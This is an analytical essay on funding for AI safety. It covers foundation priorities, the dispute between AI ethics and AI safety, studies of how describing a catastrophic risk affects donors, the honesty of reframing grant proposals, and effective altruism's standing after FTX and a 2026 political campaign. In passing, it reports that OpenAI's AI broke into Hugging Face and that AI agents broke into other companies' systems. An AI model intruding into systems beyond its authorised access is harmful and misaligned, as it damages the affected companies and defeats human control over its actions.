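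A grant's public description may also reveal little about what the grantee does. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley in 2023 that Ford mostly gives its AI grantees multiyear general support, which they can spend as they see fit. With such a grant, a civil liberties group could start studying AI weapons without asking the funder.

### The exceptions

Schmidt Sciences is the clearest exception, because it has an AI safety programme. In late 2024, however, that programme explicitly excluded research into catastrophic risks. Studies of how models fail in ordinary use can still help to prevent worse failures, for instance by showing when a model fails to follow instructions, and the programme may have widened as it grew. But if the exclusion still applied in 2025, then under a strict definition of AI safety, none of that year's main funders was clearly outside effective altruism.

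Judging by the published announcements, Hewlett and Packard have funded work on AI mainly as members of coalitions. Hewlett put $1 million into the 2017 fund, and Packard joined both the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI. Carnegie joined none of the three. Any of these foundations may have made individual grants on severe AI risk that the announcements leave out. Such grants would most likely concern the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, because a program officer who knows how governments control their arsenals can judge a study of AI's role in launch decisions.

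New foundation programmes do not necessarily cover new subjects. MacArthur is setting up a programme called AI Opportunity to widen the range of people who create, use and benefit from AI, with a focus on jobs and the economy. Ford announced a new strategy in October 2026 that divides its grants into seven areas, including democratic governance, inclusive economies and "information as a public good". *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) lists no area for AI or technology. Ford can keep funding AI work under several of the seven areas, and will publish detailed plans during 2027. It might fund work on a treaty on dangerous AI under "global cooperation", but an applicant would have to present it as work on cooperation.

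### AI ethics and AI safety

The preference for familiar subjects also reflects a disagreement among experts. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, drawing on philosophy, law, sociology and computing. Campos and Schiff point out that the field has had unusual success with governments, whose AI policy documents very often include long sections on ethics. A foundation that wanted advice on AI could therefore find respected academics whose concerns matched its own programmes.

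Many AI ethics researchers think AI safety has its priorities wrong. Existing systems already treat some people unfairly, and these people can be found and helped. Predictions of extinction depend on systems that nobody has built, and some critics call these predictions pseudoscientific. Critics also argue that lawmakers and donors have limited attention, so a speculative danger can distract them from real victims.

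AI safety researchers reply that even a small chance of a disaster that kills a large part of humanity deserves serious effort, because it would be so much worse than biased lending. If they are right about the danger, waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late.

A person can hold both positions, believing that AI discriminates today and that a later system might kill millions. The two sides disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. Researchers have tested the second question in experiments.

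Campos and Schiff describe two episodes that turned the disagreement into resentment. The first began when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google over AI's dangers in 2023, some people in AI ethics asked why he had not spoken up for her two years earlier. The second was a call by AI safety advocates, also in 2023, for a pause in AI development. Gebru had tried to launch a "Slow AI" movement, but she and other ethics researchers strongly criticised the call because it emphasised extinction, so the two groups could not campaign together for the slowdown they both wanted.

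Money also causes tension. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about a fifth of what funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and about an eighteenth of what they will probably give in 2026. The comparison leaves out foundations' other spending on public-interest AI, but it helps explain the ethics side's complaint.

Foundations rarely publish the names of the experts they consult, so their grantees have to serve as a rough guide. Humanity AI's first awards went to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, AI Now and Data & Society. None went to a technical AI safety laboratory. Katy Knight, president of the Siegel Family Endowment, said in the endowment's *Who Controls AI?* that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic challenge. A funder who believes this has little reason to consult alignment researchers.

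The dispute probably strengthened this preference but didn't create it, since the 2017 fund was already looking beyond engineers six years before the quarrels over Hinton and the pause. AI safety's history also contributed, because its founders treated AI risk mainly as a set of technical problems. Campos and Schiff argue that this left the public with little to do. Foundations that usually support unions, community groups and advocates would have had few natural grantees in such a field.

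### Proposals for common work

Several researchers have tried to bring the two sides together. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone object to the labels "short-term" and "long-term" because they combine separate questions about when a harm will occur, how certain it is, how extreme it could be and which AI capabilities cause it. For example, AI propaganda is already used in elections, but it could do extreme damage if it helped someone take over a state. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that the two groups study policies both could accept and work together to protect public debate from manipulation by AI.

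Independent audits may be the best place for a foundation to start, because groups concerned with bias and groups concerned with dangerous capabilities already want them. One team might check whether a model rejects job applicants unfairly, and another whether it explains how to make a pathogen. Both teams need access to the model, protection from lawsuits and the right to publish. A foundation could fund work on rules covering these needs without deciding which danger is worse. The groups would still disagree about timing, since bias often shows up only once a product is in use, while a dangerous model may need testing before release, or even before the company uses it internally.

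Transparency rules have a similar advantage, because one law could require companies to report both the data they trained a model on and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one.

Liability fits the two sets of harms less evenly. A company that has to compensate people its model treated unfairly has a good reason to fix the model. But no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe, which might leave no one alive to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate-sized disasters, because insurers could demand precautions before agreeing to cover a model. For larger disasters, AI safety advocates would still want rules that prevent the release of dangerous models.

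A joint project on audits would be a small step for the members of Humanity AI, which already promise to hold AI developers to high standards. It would have trouble getting funded through the current open call, which covers three subjects and requires community leadership. One member could instead use its own democracy or security budget to pay a civil rights group and a safety laboratory to test the same model.

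## How the description of a risk changes what donors do

A proposal to test AI models for biological dangers could reach one foundation as disease prevention, another as counter-terrorism and a third as a check on powerful companies. Its writer makes four choices in describing the danger:

- Whose harm: people alive now, or people who might live centuries from now.
- How large: the loss of one city, or the extinction of humanity.
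- What kind of problem: a technical fault, a security threat, an injustice or a danger to children.
- Which moral reason: a duty to protect others, the expected value of the grant (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability), or the national interest.

Researchers have tested versions of all four choices, but mostly on members of the public, and mostly by asking for opinions rather than money.

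### Whose harm

Fundraisers have long believed that people give more to one named child than to a million unnamed ones. The best-known evidence comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter asking them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced starvation. Others gave statistics about hunger in four African countries. In the first study, with 121 people, the donations were real but small, averaging $2.83 among those who read about Rokia and $1.17 among those who read the statistics.

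The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance by having half the people in that study first read a short lesson explaining that individuals attract more sympathy than statistics do. Gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In another study, with 159 people, a letter about Rokia alone raised $2.38 on average, but one that added the statistics raised only $1.43. People who did arithmetic before reading the letter also gave less to Rokia than people who answered questions about their feelings, but the two groups did not differ in what they gave in response to the statistics. These results are discouraging for anyone raising money to guard against catastrophes, whose victims are all statistical, because telling donors that they neglect such victims may only make them give less to individual ones.

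Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Across 41 studies, the average correlation between identifying a victim and the help people offered was 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation. The effect was reliable mainly in a few conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, reports that Maier and colleagues failed to reproduce the Rokia result in 2024. In their data, identifying the victim explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation, compared with about 6% in the first of the original studies.

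Two other attempts to find an effect on stated giving also failed. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports studies in which identifying the victims changed how people felt but did not reliably change how much they said they would give.

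An AI testing team therefore probably loses less than fundraisers fear by having no individual like Rokia to show donors. It still has to satisfy foundations that want to know whom a grant helped, but they ask more to measure results than out of sympathy.

Whether a description focuses on present or future people may matter more. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that people tend to discount the needs and rights of future generations. People who accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, do this much less. A fundraiser who does not know a donor's philosophy is safer talking about people alive today.

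### How large

Donors do not reliably give more when there are more victims. The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people and found that people tend to help less as the group in need gets bigger, an effect called compassion fade. But the two experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. The researchers suggested that donors who want the greatest impact might respond better to statistics. Many programme officers could respond the same way.

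People also respond more to proportions than to absolute numbers. Small and colleagues give the example of ten deaths, which cause great concern in a community of 200 and very little in a country of millions. By this reasoning, extinction should concern donors greatly, because it would kill everyone. But a grant reduces the probability of extinction only slightly, which may seem negligible to a donor. The AI team might do better to offer a complete solution to a smaller problem, for instance by promising to test every major model released during the grant.

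Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's comparison of catastrophes to the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked only these people whether the difference was bigger between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe, or between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. They counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

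| Description | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| With a very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad. The full samples were 1,251 British and 855 American adults, whom the researchers divided among these three descriptions and two others.*

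The researchers also used an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups to recruit people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the question after the plain description, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The usual arguments for preventing extinction may therefore seem much more obvious to the people making them than to their audience.

Changing people's moral judgements about a risk may not change where they want money to go. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to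 9.5%. All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and five ordinary issues, such as healthcare and education. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The same researchers found that support for preventing extinction depends heavily on whether people have to rank it against other issues. In one survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be the highest priority of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked it sixth out of eight issues on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Foundation boards have to choose between causes, so the second result is probably a better guide to their decisions.

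People who reject warnings about AI often compare its risks with other threats. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the research group Rethink Priorities, found that 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many said that other threats were more imminent. A more vivid description of extinction would not answer the second objection.

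### What kind of problem

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 American adults to find which would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

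The test measured stated preferences, and two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the winning message might not persuade anyone to act. With three messages per theme, a single bad one could lower a theme's score, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Still, the gap in scores between the weapons and extinction themes is useful to the AI testing team, which can truthfully describe its work as about weapons. The weapons theme appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

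Describing a real event may persuade people more than any theme does. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script about AI. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants.

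This evidence is suggestive but weak, because Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. But the result fits how foundations behave, since trustees find it easier to fund work on a danger when something like it has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in gives people who worry about losing control of AI a real case to describe, though it was not a catastrophe.

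Critics of AI safety fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about catastrophe on most measures.

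On the whole, the evidence suggests that headlines about existential risk do not distract people from immediate harms, although one result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall.

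But these experiments measured beliefs, not how foundations divide their budgets. A foundation that has $10 million for AI and spends $3 million on preventing biological attacks has $7 million left for everything else, however much its staff care about discrimination. The critics could therefore be right about funding even if they are wrong about the public's attention.

### Labels

The name of a cause can influence donors before they hear any argument for it. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruism funder, made a grant of $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different ways of branding the movement (*Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research*). Rethink Priorities reported three pilot studies of this kind in 2024, but they all measured how much people liked a name or description, not whether they would give.

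In one study, about 2,100 American adults saw a set of names, a set of descriptions, or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular in all three formats. "Existential security" did poorly as a name. "Longtermism" did worst in every format, including when people saw only a description, so the public seems to dislike the idea as well as the word.

A British study showed about 1,200 adults each name with its description. People liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction most. Effective altruism came only slightly lower, about level with action on climate change. Longtermism was far behind, and Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose the next least popular item, effective giving, over it. These results predate the White House AI adviser's 2025 attack on the movement's AI funding, and the name "effective altruism"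 may have become less popular since.

In the remaining study, about 1,400 Americans saw either a milder or a more controversial description of each cause. The milder description of AI work was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the other mentioned human extinction. People generally preferred the milder descriptions, but they liked pandemic preparedness just as much when the description mentioned that pandemics could destroy humanity. Strong language may put people off less when they already accept that the danger is real.

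These reactions are hard to predict by intuition. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets, in which people bet on how the British and American comparisons would turn out, and four of the six forecasts were wrong. For example, bettors expected British adults to prefer effective giving to AI safety.

### Which moral reason

Expected-value arguments persuade many effective altruists but do not seem to persuade the public. Coleman and colleagues gave about half of a sample of 568 Americans a 10–15 minute course on expected value, which taught that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if the harm would be large enough. Most of those who took the course solved its practice problems, but afterwards they gave extinction the same priority as the other group did. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%. The course may have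 made them more careful with probabilities, and so less worried.

Appealing to duty looks more promising, but the evidence is indirect. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, people's strongest reasons included the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. In an American survey of 183 people by Schubert and colleagues, agreement that there is a moral obligation to prevent extinction averaged 5.7 out of 7. Neither team tested whether appeals to duty make people give more than other appeals do.

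Describing a risk as a matter of national interest has better support from general research on giving. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated several earlier experiments with 1,403 Americans and found that people preferred to help their own group by about half a standard deviation. This effect is moderate, and seven times as large as the effect of thinking about a city on people's priorities in the extinction experiment. The study concerned charity in general, so it does not show that an appeal to patriotism would raise money for AI safety.

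Such an appeal could also backfire. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A donor who sees AI mainly as a contest with China might fund security at AI companies, which would reduce several dangers. But the same donor might also conclude that America should build powerful AI faster, which many people in AI safety would consider dangerous.

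### From the public to programme officers

None of these experiments included programme officers, trustees or very wealthy donors, so they don't show how such people respond to different descriptions of a catastrophic risk. The closest sample is a small group that Schubert and colleagues recruited through effective altruist channels, and its members were already convinced.

Some of the findings probably apply more than others to foundation staff and trustees. A programme officer compares applications and has to defend her choice, so vivid wording may influence her less. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave more to one identified victim than to a group when they saw the two appeals separately, but gave similar amounts when they saw them together. Trustees may behave more like the public, because some of them first encounter AI risk in a board paper. But unlike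 the participants on the Pennsylvania campus, they spend an institution's money and have to justify how they spend it.

The choice of problem also matters because a word such as "epidemic" or "surveillance" can determine which officer at a foundation receives the application and whether she has a budget for it. This could easily matter more than any change in sympathy, but public surveys cannot measure it because everyone in a survey reads every message.

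Researchers could test this by sending each programme officer one of two descriptions of the same project and counting how many invite a full proposal, but finding enough officers would be difficult. If 10% invited a proposal after reading one version and 15% after reading the other, the study would need about 680 officers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey of programme officers covered 150. With that many, or 75 per version, researchers could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 10% to about 28%. Fundraisers will probably have to rely on experience and on evidence from the public for some time.

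### One grant, three funders

Suppose the AI testing team takes its request for $300,000 over two years to a health funder, a security funder and a democracy funder. The descriptions below are invented for illustration.

| Funder | Opening claim | What the funder's field would gain | Tempting claim that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | AI could make it easier to start an epidemic deliberately | Health agencies learn which threats to prepare for | The tests will make patients healthier during the grant |
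| Security | AI could give terrorists skills they now lack | Officials learn how much help each model gives an attacker | The tests will give the country an advantage over its rivals |
| Democracy | AI companies decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release | Lawmakers and voters can check what companies tell them | The tests will give the public a say in which models companies release |

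In all three cases, an honest team would state the same five facts in its proposal. The team will measure how much new AI models help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It will publish its findings, except for details that could help an attacker. An attack could kill people who are alive today. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is. The tests cannot prevent an attack by themselves, because a company or government has to act on the results.

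None of these statements requires the funder to believe in extinction or to accept longtermism. The team can leave both out of the proposal without hiding anything about the work.

The three funders might still want different things. A security funder may prefer to keep most of the results secret, while a democracy funder pays mainly so that the public can see them. The team therefore has to settle its publication rules before it approaches either, or it will make promises it cannot keep.

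Better wording also has limits. In the earlier invented rubric, a good description for a health funder might raise the AI team's score for fit from 4 to 12 out of 20, but its score for people helped during the grant would still be zero.

### Whether reframing is honest

Some AI safety advocates openly plan to start with one worry and move on to another. Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising the public around jobs and children to create demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more generally. Engagious planned to address people's present concerns first, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic ones. A parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots could join a campaign for export controls on computer chips without realising it.

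Advocates can reply that people often have several good reasons to support the same policy, and that someone who would support it for any one of them loses nothing by hearing only one. In the first round of the Engagious groups, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

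This defence works only when the description covers what the money will pay for. A donor who gives to protect children has been misled if her money goes to tests for biological weapons, even if every sentence in the appeal was true. The health funder has not been misled if it knowingly pays for those tests, although the team's main worry may be something else. A reasonable rule is that the team must mention any fact about the work that would probably change the donor's decision.

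Foundations have staff who can ask questions, so they can protect themselves better than people who sign petitions. But most have few or no staff who understand AI well, so they may depend on the applicant's description more than they realise. The applicant should disclose the limits of its tests even if nobody asks.

The work itself can also change, even if no one intends to mislead. A health funder might reasonably ask for results that its trustees will recognise, such as training sessions for hospital staff. If the team spends $100,000 of its $300,000 on training, it has a third less for testing models. The team can count the training sessions when it applies for renewal, so its next proposal promises more of them, and it hires people who are good at running them. After a few years it could be a decent hospital training group that does very little testing.

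That may be good if training protects people better than the tests would have. Funders sometimes know their field better than an applicant does, and a security officer could make the tests much more realistic by explaining how attackers work. The loss is greatest when nobody else will pay for the original work, as is usually the case for research on loss of control.

A team can limit the drift by writing down the work it will do however the risk is described, such as testing each major new model, and charging separately for anything else a funder wants. General support, which Ford has said it mostly gives its AI grantees, largely avoids the problem, but it requires a funder that trusts the team's judgement. A foundation with no AI specialist may find that trust hard to justify to its board.

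## What association with effective altruism does to a cause's appeal

A trustee who cannot judge an AI laboratory's research can still look up who pays for it, who works there and who defends it in public. The link to those people makes the laboratory look better if she respects them, but may put her off before she has read the proposal if she considers them cranks or political opponents.

### What a funder's name tells a stranger

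Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AI safety groups do sound work, and that a specialist funder supports 60% of the sound groups and 20% of the others. An outsider who learns that a group has a grant from this funder should raise her estimate that its work is sound from 50% to 75%. This could be very useful to a foundation with no AI staff, because it can draw on the funder's judgement without having expertise of its own.

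She learns much less from a grant when one funder supports nearly every group. If the funder pays for 95% of the sound groups and 85% of the others, a grant raises her estimate only to 53%, while the lack of one lowers it to 25%. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the field's money in 2025. The share of groups it funds may be different, but a grant from it probably helps a group's reputation less than a refusal hurts it.

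The reasoning also depends on the outsider trusting the funder. A donor who thinks effective altruists fund their friends learns nothing about quality from the grant, and may worry about being publicly associated with them. Staff biographies can raise the same concerns, since Green-Lowe's census found few AI safety grantmakers with much experience outside the movement.

### Whether policy money is interchangeable

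Coefficient Giving argues that the source of money matters more in policy work than in buying bed nets, because lawmakers and journalists want to know who is behind a policy group. Right-of-centre groups therefore benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from recognisably European ones. Coefficient adds that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A pooled fund would lose part of the benefit of a recognisable funder, because the money would come through Coefficient whoever supplied it.

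Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A group that limits one funder to a share *c* of its budget can accept *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from that funder for each dollar it raises elsewhere. Each outside dollar therefore lets the group accept one dollar from Good Ventures if the limit is one half, but only 50 cents if it is one third. A group at its limit that loses an outside donor may have to give up some of its main grant too.

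Partly for these reasons, Coefficient estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It made this estimate in an appeal for donors and gave no supporting data.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives legislative staff the same policy paper with different funders named on the cover, which would be the best test. The indirect evidence is strongest for American conservatives. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). In early 2025, Rethink Priorities briefly described effective altruism to Americans who had not heard of it, and 67% of Democrats liked it, compared with 50% of Republicans. A conservative policy group funded by effective altruists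 would have to justify that funding to other conservatives.

Some people in Washington clearly judge AI work by its funders. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a biosecurity researcher called effective altruism's growing presence in Washington "an epic infiltration". The researcher spoke only anonymously, for fear of "blowback" from funders linked to the movement. This is one person's view, but it points to another problem with concentrated funding. If critics keep quiet because they may need a grant, outsiders have reason to discount the praise they hear.

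None of this shows that a new funder would change a lawmaker's vote. Opponents who attack a group's funders could attack its staff or its arguments instead. The claim about European groups is plausible but has even less evidence. The argument also applies much less to technical research, where another laboratory can check a result regardless of who funded it.

### What FTX's collapse did

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor until the company collapsed in November 2022. A court later convicted him of fraud. He had promised to give away his whole fortune, which was once estimated at more than $22 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that his foundations had funded organisations in fields from biotechnology to journalism. The foundations stopped giving, which was the most certain effect on grantees and had little to do with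 reputation.

FTX's collapse damaged the movement's reputation among its own members. Sleegers and Moss surveyed them in December 2022 (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 2023). Members' satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders. About 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism, the most direct measure available of willingness to be linked with it. A year later, average satisfaction had fallen again, from 6.99 to 6.77 (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, 2024). The real fall was probably larger, since people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

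Small donors pulled back too. The number of people giving each month through EA Funds, the movement's pooled funds, had risen every year since 2017 but began to fall in December 2022. By September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, fell by about 70%. Reputation can't explain all of this, because a large publicity campaign for a book by one of the movement's founders had boosted interest in 2022, and the loss of FTX's funding left less money for outreach.

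The public barely associated effective altruism with the collapse of FTX. Of 233 students who had come across the movement, only 13 mentioned FTX when interviewers asked them about it. People who raised money for the movement's central organisations said that large donors mostly carried on as before. A couple became more cautious about funding movement-building, a few gave more to fill the gap, and fundraising for particular causes was almost unaffected. These were informal impressions, and the fundraisers had an interest in sounding calm. Still, they suggest that a donor can support work on pandemics or AI while keeping away from the movement that promotes it.

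None of these surveys covered whether FTX had changed mainstream foundations' minds about AI safety. Most of these foundations had given nothing to AI safety beforehand, so they had no grants to withdraw, and any effect would have been to deter them from making a first one.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and the heads of leading AI companies then called for slower development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). The Trump administration opposed any slowdown, and within a week its officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

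*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected the first attacks. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who had already attacked the field's funding in 2025, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

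The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their concern for animals, and of caring more about future people than living ones. The memo also listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the movement's network. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" highlighted his sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once ran Open Philanthropy.

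The officials' posts were evidently part of a common effort, which Gold (2026) calls a "meme campaign" in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Paid influencers were spreading a similar message and had started much earlier. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that defended the AI industry or attacked "AI doomers". The marketing company Urban Legend appears to have organised the work. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This does not show that the White House directed the influencers or that they directed its officials.

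In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published by student journalists at Stanford, alleged that effective altruists had planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of charities, research groups and political committees. Shared funding alone is not enough to establish that groups coordinated a message, though groups with the same funder often share aims and some may well plan together. The September calls for a slowdown came from executives of competing companies.

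### What the campaign has changed so far

There is no documented case of a donor withdrawing, or a grantee losing money, because of the campaign. This is weak evidence that the campaign had no effect, since foundations take months to decide on grants and rarely explain refusals. There is also no public record when a programme officer decides not to take an AI proposal to her board.

The observable signs so far do not suggest much damage. Anthropic, the campaign's main target, had a record stock market listing two months later, although investors, who look for profits, worry less about embarrassment than a foundation's trustees do. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in October. The article also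 describes the movement as still growing. But Robinson was comparing the present with the difficult years after FTX, and people who attend such a conference have usually already made up their minds about the movement.

Forlini suggests the campaign may have backfired, because public hostility to AI seemed to grow after it began. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. One poll cannot show an increase, though, and hostility may also have grown because the public had just heard about Coxon's resignation, the executives' warnings and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

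Republican support for effective altruism had begun to fall before the campaign against it. Rethink Priorities surveyed attitudes in the summer of 2024 and again in early 2025, and found a small drop in support that was larger among Republicans. If a future survey finds a further drop among Republicans, researchers would have to separate the campaign's effect from this earlier decline. The attacks may matter most to conservative donors, whom Coefficient says policy groups need.

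Legal risk could make boards more nervous than insults do. In September the Justice Department warned that anyone whose public activity furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, connects the warning to officials' belief that China was paying for opposition to data centres. The warning was not aimed at effective altruism, but a cautious foundation's lawyers might well advise it to avoid AI campaigns of any kind.

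### Whether people who know the movement like it

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, answered the administration in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer 2026). He wrote that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, citing The Economist. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey of about 5,600 American adults supports this claim. Among respondents who knew what effective altruism was, 65–70% viewed it favourably and 20–28% unfavourably. Those who had also heard of FTX viewed it less favourably.

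But only 1–2% of the sample knew what effective altruism was, so the majority is based on about 56 to 112 people. The survey also came more than a year before the campaign. Polls that only ask people whether they know the movement are much less reliable. After FTX's collapse, YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* explains why this is almost certainly wrong. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of the movement, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks. If YouGov's respondents were similar, nearly nine in ten of those who said they were familiar with effective altruism did not really know what it was.

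Singer also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development. People can share that concern without approving of effective altruism or having heard of it. For fundraisers, the more useful finding is that so few people know of the movement. The label probably matters most among a small number of well-informed people, including many journalists, congressional staff and foundation officers.

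### Critics on the left and inside AI safety

The administration accuses effective altruists of trying to hold back the AI industry, while critics on the left accuse them of serving it. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. A mainstream foundation that associates with the movement could therefore lose support on either side.

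In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026), Jacob Davis argues that Coefficient's AI grants largely pay for conferences, fellowships and think tanks that employ other effective altruists. By his count, nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health. He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because it is no longer neglected and nobody has a reliable technical plan for solving it.

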